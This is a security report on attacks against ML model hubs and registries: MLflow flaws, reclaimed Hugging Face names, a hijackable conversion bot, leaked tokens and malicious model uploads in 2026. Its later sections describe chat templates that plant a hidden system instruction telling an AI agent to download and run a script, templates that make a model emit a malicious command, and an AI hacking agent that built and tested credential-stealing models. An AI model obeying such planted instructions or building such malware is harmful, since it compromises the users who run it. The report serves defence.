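An attacker also gains more by stealing from a private registry, because its weights and training data may exist nowhere else. Public hubs host private repositories too, as the July intrusion showed, but almost everything on a company's own server is private.

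Tampering with a private model may also be harder to discover, because the only other copy may be on the machine of the person who trained it. Many people have old copies of a popular public model and can compare them with the current one. People also tend to trust their company's internal server, and may routinely load pickle files from it that they would never load from a stranger.

An outsider's main obstacle is getting in, but an employee or contractor may already have all the access needed to exploit CVE-2026-2651.

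### Exploitation so far

There is no public sign that anyone has used CVE-2026-2651 in a real attack. On 26 May 2026, the day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note to MITRE's record that lists a proof of concept but no exploitation. CISA rates the technical impact as total and the attack as not automatable. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-2651* shows an EPSS score of 0.001, which means an estimated chance of about 0.1% that the flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. EPSS estimates depend heavily on observed attacks, so they are probably a poor guide to misuse by an employee inside a company's network.

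CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* recorded attacks exploiting another MLflow flaw from 129 internet addresses over 17 days, beginning on 20 July. The flaw left parts of the server open to anyone, even when the administrator had turned on logins. Outsiders could submit jobs, read their results and insert false records of how a model had behaved.

CrowdSec linked 79% of the attempts to taking over infrastructure, 17% to preparing ransomware and 5% to stealing data. These figures count attempts, not successful break-ins, and CrowdSec had to infer the attackers' aims. Still, they suggest that most people who scan the internet for MLflow servers want the machine and its credentials. CrowdSec's sensors might never detect a criminal who wanted to alter one company's fraud model, because that attacker would behave differently.

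In August attackers began stealing cloud credentials through CVE-2026-64849, which has a severity score of 9.3 and also requires no login. MLflow can notify an outside address when the registry changes, and it has a function for testing that address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849*, the server checked the address it was given but not the addresses it was redirected to. An attacker could therefore make the server fetch a page from inside the company's cloud network and return the contents. The targets included the metadata service, which was also a source of credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion.

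Arghire reports that these attacks started within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August. None of these accounts mentions altered models, though stolen cloud credentials might let an attacker change model files in storage without using MLflow.

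Fairly few MLflow servers seem to be reachable by strangers. Bitsight's *Lfprojects Mlflow Global Footprint* counts 655 in the United States, 46.39% of the total, which implies about 1,400 worldwide. By comparison, eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports more than 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools. Most MLflow servers are presumably on private networks, which internet scans miss.

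### How much patching and isolation help

A company can remove much of this risk with ordinary precautions such as upgrading MLflow. Version 3.15.0 and later versions fix CVE-2026-2651, both flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the listing and reading flaws in the table. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* dates version 3.18.0 to 4 November 2026, so the fixes have been available for months.

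Installing updates promptly sometimes protects users before attackers know about a flaw. MLflow's maintainers released the fix for CVE-2026-2652 on 20 February, almost three months before the CVE list published the flaw and five months before CrowdSec saw the first attack. Patching helped less with CVE-2026-64849, because attackers could bypass the protection MLflow had added against this kind of attack in version 3.10.0.

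MLflow's logins are optional. A server without them has no user permissions to bypass, so an attacker who can reach it may not need CVE-2026-2651. With logins on and the flaw patched, the stolen marketing account in the example could not overwrite the fraud model.

Network isolation keeps out the strangers who carried out most of the known attacks. MLflow's maintainers have recommended it since at least 2023. In an advisory that GitLab reproduces, they also advise companies to limit the server's cloud credentials to MLflow's own files, so that anyone who steals them gets access to less. Isolation does not stop an employee, or an outsider with an employee's account and a connection to the company network. In versions up to 3.4.0, according to GitLab's list, a malicious website could also get around it by using a visitor's browser to send commands to an MLflow server that the browser could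 reach.

If a company cannot upgrade immediately, SentinelOne suggests turning off artifact serving and relying on the storage provider's own access controls, or blocking multipart uploads before they reach the server. Either step would block attacks that exploit CVE-2026-2651, but some users might be unable to save large models.

MLflow has also made altered files less dangerous to load. Version 3.11.1 added more support for model formats that do not use pickle, and improved a setting that makes MLflow refuse pickle files. According to the release notes, this setting had previously been ineffective for "pyfunc", MLflow's general-purpose format for Python models, so some companies may have thought they were protected when they weren't. The same release can record hashes of the software packages a model needs. MLflow's maintainers say this blocks installation if someone has modified a package,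 but the hashes do not cover the model file itself.

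## Taking over a trusted name or a trusted bot account

An attacker can change what people download from a public hub by obtaining a name, account or access token that users already trust. Unlike the MLflow attacks, this does not require flaws in the server's permission checks. Since 2023, researchers have demonstrated several ways of doing this on Hugging Face.

### Registering a name that its owner gave up

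Account names on Hugging Face are unique, but a name becomes available again when its owner deletes the account. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, showed that anyone could register such a name and upload a model under the old identifier. Every program that still used that identifier to download the original model would then receive the replacement.

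They explain the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, which has a popular model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model get an error until an attacker registers the name and recreates the model. The programs then work again without any change to their code. The error gives users some protection, because someone will probably replace the missing model within days if a clinic's software stops working. The attacker is left mostly with software that runs rarely, or that has been using a copy on disk and has not yet needed to fetch the model again.

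In the second variant, a larger company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, transfers the models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old identifier to the new one, so the clinic's software keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model under the old identifier, the redirect stops and the clinic's software fetches the attacker's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this variant may draw less suspicion because there is no downtime. It also gives the attacker better targets, since a busy, well-maintained service may keep using the old identifier for years.

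In both variants the attacker gets only the name, not the previous owner's private repositories or credentials. The attacker also has to wait for an author with useful downloads to leave, and can't simply pick a famous laboratory. Code pinned to a specific commit would fail instead of loading the attacker's files.

Most code does not request one. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used the transformers library. They reported that 99% of the repositories they analysed were open to silent substitution of a model. Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for identifiers whose author accounts no longer existed, and found thousands of repositories containing them, including some well-known projects. The identifiers also appeared in documentation, default settings and example notebooks. An identifier in an old notebook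 is much less dangerous than one in a running service, so the number of projects is a poor guide to how many machines an attacker could reach.

### The demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Cloud companies list many Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, has a catalogue called Model Garden, where customers can deploy a Hugging Face model in a few steps. A green tick marks the models that Google has verified for deployment.

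Saraf and Balassiano found several models with a tick whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the names and used the old identifier to upload a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects back to an attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands on the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they got access to the environment running it.

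This environment was a dedicated container with limited scope inside Google's cloud. The researchers did not report reaching Google's own systems or other customers' models. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the deployed model. They described this as an initial access point into the user's Azure environment, so what an attacker gains depends on what the user has allowed the endpoint to do. Even an endpoint with few permissions receives the text or images sent to the model, and an attacker who controlled it could probably read them.

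A customer of either company might have picked a model from their cloud provider's catalogue without ever visiting Hugging Face, perhaps reassured by the tick. But the tick meant only that Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI, not that the author's name still belonged to the same people. Saraf and Balassiano found the same weakness on Kaggle, Google's data science site, which offered several models under names that anyone could claim.

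Saraf and Balassiano removed the malicious code from both models after the demonstrations. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and stops customers from deploying them. That would have prevented the demonstration on Vertex AI. Unless Google also checks whether an account has changed owners, though, the scans might miss an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion, because the author would seem to exist again by the next scan. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions no comparable change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and neither do Saraf and Balassiano, who wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

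### Hugging Face's list of retired names

By then Hugging Face had known about the problem for almost two years. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* described a version of the attack in 2023, under the name AIJacking. The company's researchers used archived copies of Hugging Face's pages to list authors from earlier years, then checked which had since changed their names. They found tens of accounts open to takeover. One was "sberbank-ai", the former name of "ai-forever", whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The researchers registered the old name.

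Hugging Face replied that it had an internal mechanism to retire popular names so that nobody could register them again. The mechanism had missed "sberbank-ai", and the company added that name by hand after the report. In The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that Hugging Face could deal with all the less popular names manually. According to the article, Caspi also claimed that the demonstration put hundreds of thousands of developers' applications at risk. That figure seems to include every download as a separate application, so the real number was probably much smaller.

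*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 applications on three hubs between September 2024 and December 2025, including 938,602 Hugging Face Spaces, and found that people could still reuse deleted names. The paper recommends that hubs copy GitHub, which restricts the reuse of high-impact names.

Hugging Face could go further and never release a name that has hosted a public model. A new user who wanted that name would have to choose another, and an author who deleted an account by mistake would need help to get it back. Both seem like minor inconveniences. The rule would stop both variants of the attack, except where somebody has already registered the old name.

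### Web addresses that change hands

Gu and colleagues found a similar flaw in the web addresses of Spaces. Hugging Face forms each address by joining the account's name to the application's name with a hyphen. Both names can contain hyphens, so an application called "space-name" under the account "user" would get the same address as one called "name" under the account "user-space". While the first application exists, Hugging Face adds random characters to the second one's address. If the first owner deletes the application, the second owner can take over the original address. Any website that still embeds the deleted application will show its visitors whatever the new owner puts there.

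For 438,967 of the Spaces, an attacker could register an unused account name and claim the address once the owner deletes the application. The attacker would gain from this only if another website still embedded the deleted Space. Deletions are common (the researchers counted 5,069 in 30 days in spring 2025), but embedding seems to be rarer. They found 152 websites that embedded a Space, and only nine of these embedded a deleted one whose address an attacker could claim. Nine is a minimum, because their search covered only part of the web, but it is a better guide to the present danger than 438,967. The researchers managed to contact eight of the nine websites.

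An attacker who takes over an address this way can put a fake login page on someone else's website, under a genuine Hugging Face address, but can't alter any model or dataset on the hub.

### Claiming a name before its owner does

The torchtriton attack of 2022 succeeded because a stranger could publish a package under the name of a component that PyTorch distributed elsewhere. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* applies the same idea to model hubs. An attacker can also register a company's name before the company does.

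5stars217's *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) describes an attacker who creates a Hugging Face organisation in a company's name and misleads the company's engineers into joining. The attacker can then read and change everything the engineers upload to it. Anyone can create an organisation under any unused name, with an email address from any domain. 5stars217 had found no more effective way to get malicious models in front of people. Unlike re-registering a deleted name, this attack gives access to private uploads, but the attacker has to fool real employees, any of whom might ask who set up the organisation.

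Gu and colleagues found that an attacker might get into a company's Space without deceiving anyone. Hugging Face issues temporary login tokens for private Spaces, and it did not cancel them when an account name passed to a new owner. An attacker could register the name a company was likely to choose, create a private Space named after a likely application, obtain a token, and then delete the Space and the account. If the company later registered the same two names, the old token would let the attacker into its Space, even if it was private.

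The researchers argue that public information makes the names easy to predict. Of 8,462 organisations with Spaces on Hugging Face, 51% had the same name as an organisation on GitHub. The application's name is much harder to guess, because even among those organisations, only 4.9% of Spaces exactly matched the name of one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. Each token also expires after 24 hours, so the attacker would have to repeat the process until the company arrived. This might suit someone targeting one company, but it would be a poor way to attack many at once.

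### The safetensors conversion bot

Hugging Face used to encourage people to move from pickle files to the safer safetensors format by offering a conversion service. A user entered a repository's identifier, and the service loaded its PyTorch file and saved the weights in the new format. An official account called SFconvertbot then opened a pull request offering the converted file to the repository's owner. Users could request this for any public repository, including other people's.

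In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how an attacker could take over the conversion service by submitting a model. The service opened pickle files without restrictions, so when HiddenLayer's researchers submitted a model from their own repository with code embedded in it, the code ran on the live service.

According to the service's published source code, the bot's access token was an environment variable in the same container. The researchers also confirmed that the container could send data to an outside server. An attacker could therefore have stolen the token, though the researchers chose not to take it.

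With the token, an attacker could have sent malicious pull requests as the official bot to any repository on the hub, which then hosted more than 500,000 models. But the token would not have let the attacker accept those requests. A repository's owner had to approve each one before it changed the files that users receive by default, so the number of altered models would have depended on how many owners approved the requests.

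Many owners trusted the bot. It had made 42,657 contributions by then. Microsoft and Google, which hosted 905 models between them by HiddenLayer's count, had accepted its changes in some of their repositories. For one image model, downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month, Google had accepted the bot's request but rejected someone else's edit to the description page. The researchers found no sign that this model had been compromised.

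Owners would have found it hard to spot a malicious request. They can read the changed lines in a proposed edit to ordinary code, but a converted model arrives as a new file full of numbers. An owner could write a program to compare the old and new weights, since conversion should not change them, but few people would do this when Hugging Face's own bot was offering a safer version of their model.

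The researchers also looked for a way to tamper with genuine conversions. An attacker who could alter the service while it was running might make it change every model converted afterwards. The owners would be expecting the pull request, so they would be even more likely to accept it. Users converting a private repository had to give the service their own token, which the attacker could also steal and use to open that user's other private models and datasets. To test whether such changes would persist, the researchers used only an imitation of the service in their own Space, so this part of the attack is less certain than the rest.

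HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so it could shut down the service or add safeguards. Gu and colleagues describe the flaw in the past tense, but neither account explains how it was repaired. As with the dataset workers, a safer design would keep the token out of the container that opens untrusted files. An attacker who took over the container could still tamper with the models it converted, but could not write to other users' repositories as the bot.

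In the closest known real case, an intruder took over an automated account at Hugging Face in July 2026, two years after HiddenLayer described its attack.

### Leaked tokens with write permission

A token with write permission is more useful to an attacker than a deleted name or the conversion bot, because nobody has to give up an account or accept a request. The attacker can add a commit directly to a model that people already use.

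In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that programmers had left by mistake. Lanyado (2023) reported in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 still worked and gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these, 655 tokens had write permission, 77 of them to organisations' repositories. The researchers had full read and write access to the organisations behind three well-known families of language models, Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom. They could also write to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

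The researchers tested this access by creating a model repository called "test" inside Meta's Llama organisation. They did not report changing any existing model. An attacker could have replaced the weights of Llama 2, although the change would have appeared in the repository's history, where Meta's staff or an attentive user might have noticed it.

The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models. Some of the tokens were an older type, issued to whole organisations, that Hugging Face had supposedly withdrawn. Hugging Face's Python library rejected them at login, but the hub's servers still accepted them for reading. The researchers made a small change to the library and downloaded one of Microsoft's private models. Hugging Face fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their exposed tokens on the same day.

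People have continued to leak tokens. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes Truffle Security's 2026 scan of every public dataset on the hub. The scan found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write permission and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. About 700 had leaked elsewhere before the datasets' publishers collected them along with other public text and code. In 63 cases, the owners had leaked tokens in their own datasets. One of these owners, an administrator of several organisations that publish training data, left a token with write permission in one of those organisations' datasets. Such a token would be especially useful to someone who wanted to poison training data.

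Gu and colleagues searched the source code and container images of applications on the three hubs and found 3,418 different credentials, most of them for other services, in 4,846 applications. Developers often build one application on top of another, so leaked tokens get copied too. An official application on Replicate, a rival hub, contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token was in 76 other applications.

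| Search | Where | Hugging Face tokens | With write permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanyado, November 2023 | Public code on GitHub and Hugging Face | 1,681, all working | 655 |
| Gu and colleagues, September 2024 to December 2025 | Applications on three hubs | 125, not all necessarily working | Not reported |
| Ayrey, 2026 | Public datasets on Hugging Face | 787, all working | 237 |

The three searches covered different places, so the table does not show whether leaks have become more or less common since 2023.

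Applications can also leak credentials while they run. Hugging Face hid the button for viewing an application's logs from everyone except its developers, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could still request the logs of a public Space. Their software flagged 936 Spaces that might be printing secrets in their logs. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests a true total of fewer than 200. The logs of 15 Spaces exposed tokens that would have let a stranger edit the running application. Hugging Face has fixed several of the flaws the researchers reported and paid them $2,369, but the researchers wrote that the log problem remained open.

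After the Spaces incident of May 2024, Hugging Face said it was improving its ability to find leaked tokens and "proactively invalidate them". According to Ayrey, the company now scans every upload to a public repository and emails the author if it finds a working credential. It automatically cancels Hugging Face tokens only when they belong to paying Enterprise organisations. Other users have to act on the email, and many don't.

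Lanyado recommended in 2023 that Hugging Face either revoke exposed tokens or notify their owners. Revoking all of them would be safer, because anyone who has read the public file can already use the tokens, and revoking a token disables every copy at once, however many datasets contain it. Programs that depend on the revoked tokens would stop working until the owners created new ones.

### Evidence of criminal use

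None of these researchers reported that criminals had used a reclaimed name, the conversion bot or one of the leaked tokens to alter a model. HiddenLayer asked whether someone might have compromised the conversion service before its test, but had no evidence that anyone had. Nobody has published a check of the bot's 42,657 contributions, so it is still unknown whether anyone did.

Takeovers of deleted names should be easier to look for. Hugging Face presumably knows which account names have changed hands, and could search for new owners who recreated a previous owner's models. It has not announced the results of any such search. Outsiders can compare a name's current owner with the one shown on archived pages, much as Legit Security did, but the archives have many gaps.

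The evidence for credential theft is stronger and includes the 2024 Spaces incident, but Hugging Face did not report that anyone used the exposed secrets to alter a model.

Gu and colleagues also found 27 applications with backdoors, in the ordinary security sense of hidden code that lets an outsider in. Some had been online for more than a year, and at least one had spread when another user copied it. The hubs had removed only eight by the time the paper was written. The researchers treat these applications as signs of active exploitation, but do not report that the people behind them had taken over anyone else's name or account.

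Leaked tokens seem more likely to attract criminals than the other methods in this section. Searching public files for credentials takes little effort, criminals already do it to break into cloud accounts, and a single valid token can give write access to a popular model within minutes. To exploit a deleted name, a criminal would have to watch for a suitable author to leave and register the name before anyone else did.

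## Malicious uploads to public hubs and what scans of them count

An attacker with no stolen token or reclaimed name can still easily open a free account on a public hub and upload something harmful. A new name attracts few downloads on its own, so attackers put much of their effort into the lure. Three campaigns on Hugging Face in 2026 used quite different lures, and researchers have not confirmed any victims of them.

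### A copy of an OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026, the top trending repository on Hugging Face was Open-OSS/privacy-filter. An attacker had copied its description page almost word for word from OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the only difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script.

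The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. After several more downloads, the command installed an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other secrets and sends them to an attacker. It took saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, along with Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and credentials for remote servers. A thief can sometimes use a stolen cookie to enter an account without the password or the second login step. The attack worked only on Windows. On other systems, the script failed without an error message.

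Because the command was stored outside Hugging Face, the attacker could change what victims received without changing any file in the repository.

The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked computer-generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, so it was probably online for about a day. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it, but did not report how many people had run it.

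Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account that had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. The repositories had names that suggested versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and they contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. HiddenLayer also found a possible link to an earlier attack on users of npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. The attackers may have added model hubs to the places where they already planted malicious software.

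### A trojan uploaded first and armed later

People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which bundle the weights with other things the model needs, including a chat template. The template is a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives, and it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

On 22 November 2026 a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on Hugging Face. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably so the account would appear in later searches. The other two offered "uncensored" language models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark, Düzgün (2026) found a Windows program attached to the end of each model file. Software that runs GGUF files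 reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so the models worked normally and the hidden program did nothing.

On 26 November the attacker replaced both chat templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the program hidden in the model file and start it. Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough to start the program. Anyone who had downloaded a model before 26 November had the program but not the template that produced the PowerShell line, and a user who had pinned the earlier commit would not have received the new template.

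The hidden program was a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control the computer. It recorded keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, looked for two brands of cryptocurrency wallet, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It also stole saved passwords from three browsers, although it could not read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*).

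The two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). They were still online that day, but Cornelißen found them disabled on 29 November, so the versions with the trigger were available for three days at most. Nobody has reported how many of the downloads came after the trigger was added, or whether any user ran the command. Some users would probably have been suspicious of a model that began every answer with the same command.

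Malspark found three more malicious models from an account called timdedid. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This backdoor is in the template, so it doesn't require altered weights. No person has to copy anything, but the model must obey the instruction and the agent must have permission to run commands. All three repositories held the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, which may be too small to follow such an instruction reliably. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

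Researchers had already demonstrated both techniques in laboratories. Düzgün writes that the company Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates, and that work on hiding malware in model files goes back to 2021. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining a program appended to a model file with a template armed days later.

### Credential stealers built by an AI agent

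On 24 November, two days before Mir2k armed its templates, another new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". The name suggested an improved version of one of Meta's small language models, but instead of weights, the files contained code for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, a software security company.

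The attacker included three ways for the code to run. The first worked only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. The second relied on pickle files, which recent versions of PyTorch don't run by default. The third tried to escape the restricted environment in which the transformers library processes chat templates. The library blocks this, but some other model servers don't restrict templates in the same way.

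Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had uploaded it, apparently as a test. It was designed to send stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, much as the July intruder had done, so it published the attacker's own secrets, including a database password, a list of tasks and a key for using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog did not identify the person directing it. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had relayed a warning from the security company Check Point about criminal use of these agents.

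This attacker wanted credentials from servers more than from personal computers. The code collected environment variables and the tokens that Kubernetes gives to containers. Five hours after the first model, the same account published a second one under a new name. The second model contained no weights, and its code searched for the settings of what looked like one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face displayed no warning about it.

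Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two were finished attack models, and the rest were tests or places to store stolen data. The evidence about victims is better here than in the other campaigns because JFrog could check where stolen data would have arrived. It found no data from a real victim.

### Why a download is not a victim

A large download count on Hugging Face is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, including requests that ask only for information about a file and do not fetch it. By default it counts requests for the small configuration file, so a program can raise the count without downloading any weights. The totals also aren't adjusted for repeated downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. The 244,000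 downloads of the fake Privacy Filter average about four a second over 18 hours, which a simple script on one computer could produce.

Dataset download counts are a little harder to inflate. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes how the hub counts all the files that one IP address fetches within five minutes as one download. One address could still add 288 downloads a day by fetching files every five minutes.

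For GGUF models, the hub counts downloads of each file separately, so a user who copies a repository containing the same model in five sizes adds five downloads. Security companies' automated checks may also add downloads. Malspark had to request files from the hub for its scan and could have contributed a few of the 2,428 downloads it reported for the five malicious models.

The title of Düzgün's report describes those downloads as "2400+ Victims", although Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Düzgün concludes that the number of affected users must be equal or lower. That is probably right for people who downloaded directly from Hugging Face, but one download to a company's shared server could reach many employees, and the count leaves out copies on other sites.

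In each campaign, users also had to run something after downloading the files. The fake Privacy Filter could harm only people who started its script on Windows, and the Mir2k models only those who ran the suggested command. The number of infected computers could therefore be far below the number of downloads, or even zero.

There may have been victims even though none have been confirmed. People whose passwords are stolen rarely find out which file was responsible, and in the first two campaigns the best evidence would be on servers the attackers controlled. An attacker also doesn't need many victims, since a single computer with a cryptocurrency wallet or keys to a company's cloud account could make the effort worthwhile.

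### Five malicious models or 51,700

Malspark reported scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and finding five malicious ones, or one in about 655,000. Protect AI, one of the two security companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses, reported in *4M Models Scanned* that by 1 April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. It therefore flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned, roughly 24,000 times Malspark's rate.

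Most of the difference comes from what each scan counts. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, so its total can include a model that an honest researcher saved as a pickle with an unusual function in it. The company argues that a scanner cannot safely judge intent because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This policy makes sense for a company deciding which files to allow on its servers, but it makes the total a poor estimate of the number of attacks. Malspark counted only models in which it found instructions or hidden programs that would harm the user.

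The two scans also examined different files. Malspark concentrated on chat templates, parsing 572,184 of them, and on extra data hidden in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. All five malicious models were among these, a rate of about one in 45,000. Protect AI's scanner looks for code in many formats, including pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files. Malspark could easily have missed a model with a malicious pickle and a clean template, and Protect AI might have missed one with a poisoned template.

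Another reason is that Protect AI added up its findings over several months and 4.47 million model versions, whereas Malspark looked at what was online on one day. By then Hugging Face had disabled the fake Privacy Filter and the repositories made by the ARTEX agent, so none of them is among the five. The same may be true of the fake Qwen2 models that secretly mined cryptocurrency, which Antipov (2026) reported at the end of October in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

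| Scan | What it covered | What counted as a finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI, January 2024 | Over 400,000 models | Functions that can run arbitrary code | 3,354 models |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories | Unsafe or suspicious issues, regardless of intent | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models |
| Malspark, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, 226,310 of them with GGUF files | Templates or hidden programs meant to cause harm | 5 models |

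News reports sometimes miss these distinctions. In January 2024 Protect AI wrote that 3,354 models used functions that "can execute arbitrary code", and that Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported the same 3,354 as models that "had malicious code". Some of them may have contained malicious code, but Protect AI had shown only that they could run code.

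None of these totals shows how many malicious uploads there are. Malspark's five is a minimum for a few techniques on a single day. What counts as a "malicious upload" is also debatable. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* on pages that steered players towards an infostealer. A scan that counted such pages would find thousands, but many of their victims were probably looking for a game cheat and had no interest in machine learning.

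If malicious models are as rare as Malspark's figure suggests, even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious model and wrongly flags one harmless model in a thousand. On a hub of 3.27 million models, it would flag about 3,270 harmless models and five malicious ones. Users who see that many warnings may reasonably start to ignore them.

### How many models need their own loading code

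Some of what scanners flag is legitimate, because some models need their own loading code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common such models are on five hubs. They identified them by a tag for custom code or by the names of Python files that the loading libraries use.

On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had custom loading code. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub had only 16 and 26 repositories, all with custom loading code. Most people can therefore refuse custom code and still use nearly everything on Hugging Face, though the exceptions include some of the best-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

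The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. Repositories often contain old or unused scripts, so they traced which files could run while a model was loading and kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They checked these with three programs that search source code for risky patterns and with YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware.

Bandit, one of the three programs, flagged 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But 78% of its warnings there were about "assert" statements, which check that a condition holds and are rarely dangerous. A second program, CodeQL, flagged 5.16%, and over 98% of its alerts were about comparing secrets in a way that might reveal them through timing. Siddiq and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor security habits. Many of the alerts may be mistakes, because language model developers call pieces of text "tokens", and a program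 searching for secrets could misclassify these as access tokens.

Semgrep, the third program, produced more worrying results. It flagged 4.60% of the repositories, mostly for opening pickles or similar files unsafely, and in several hundred cases for running text as code. A malicious author gains little from these weaknesses, since a user who allows custom code already lets the author run anything. They matter when the author is honest but someone else can supply a harmful file for the code to open.

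YARA found matches in 6.98% of the repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design. The researchers do not consider the matches clear evidence of malware. They also ran four model-file scanners, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is mildly reassuring, but those scanners mainly examine saved models and not the Python files around them.

To learn how developers see the risk, the researchers read 612 online discussions about the settings that allow custom code. Many people only wanted to get a model working and complained about version conflicts or cloud services that would not run the code. Others feared malicious code and did not want to turn the setting on, and some edited the model's files by hand to avoid it. A few misunderstood the setting, thinking that it only allowed a library to read a model's metadata or that it did the same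 job as pinning a commit. The sample doesn't measure how common each view is, because people who copy the setting from a model page without considering the risk have no reason to start a discussion.

### What scanners miss

Scanners work best when the harmful code is in a file they examine and resembles known malware. The attackers of 2026 avoided one or both conditions. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its harmful command from another site. The second ARTEX model had no weights, so a scanner that looks for malicious pickles would find none. In one Mir2k model, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the signatures that antivirus programs look for. In the other, the trojan was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on either Mir2k model.

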